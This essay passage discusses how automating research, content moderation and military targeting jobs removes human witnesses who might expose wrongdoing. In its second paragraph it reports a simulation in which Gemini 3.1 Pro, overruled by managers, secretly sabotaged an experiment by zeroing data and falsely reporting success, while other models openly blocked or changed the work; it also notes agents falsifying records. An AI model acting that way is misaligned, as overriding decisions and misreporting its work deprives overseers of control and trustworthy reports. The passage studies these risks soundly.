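In AI research, agents take over tasks rather than whole jobs. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The researchers who have resigned over safety, or tried to stop a contract from inside, had influence partly because their employers needed them, and they may have much less influence by that date.

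An agent in a research job might object in a worse way than they did. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, managers had overruled an agent that objected to an experiment on an AI model. In that role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the run that the researchers describe in most detail, it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The ten other models never did, although most of them sometimes blocked or changed the work and told the team.

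### Fewer people harmed, fewer witnesses

Replacing moderators with software spares people some harm. If software removes a video of a massacre before anyone reviews it, no moderator has to see it or relive it at night. Few people who have read the testimony from Nairobi would want to keep someone in that job merely as a possible whistleblower. But automation doesn't remove all the harm, because the moderators who stay may get the most disturbing and difficult cases, and the blame when the software fails. Those who lose their jobs may also end up worse off.

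The loss is harder to see because it consists of warnings that nobody gives. In exercises, Maven let about 20 people match a targeting cell of more than 2,000. If each person in such a cell independently has a 0.2% chance of exposing a serious crime, the chance that at least one does so is 98% with 2,000 people, 86% with 1,000, 33% with 200 and 4% with 20. The number of people exposed to harm falls in proportion to the staff, but the chance that someone reports a crime falls only slightly at first. An organisation could therefore automate half of a harmful job and lose little oversight, but automating the last tenth is much riskier.

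Machines can make up for some of this because, as Köbis and colleagues point out, delegating to them may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An agent's log may contain the order and everything the agent did in response. But the log usually belongs to the organisation that gave the order, and the laptop tests show that some agents will falsify records if their user asks. A few outside inspectors with access to the logs might replace many of the lost witnesses, if the organisation could not edit the logs or dismiss the inspectors.
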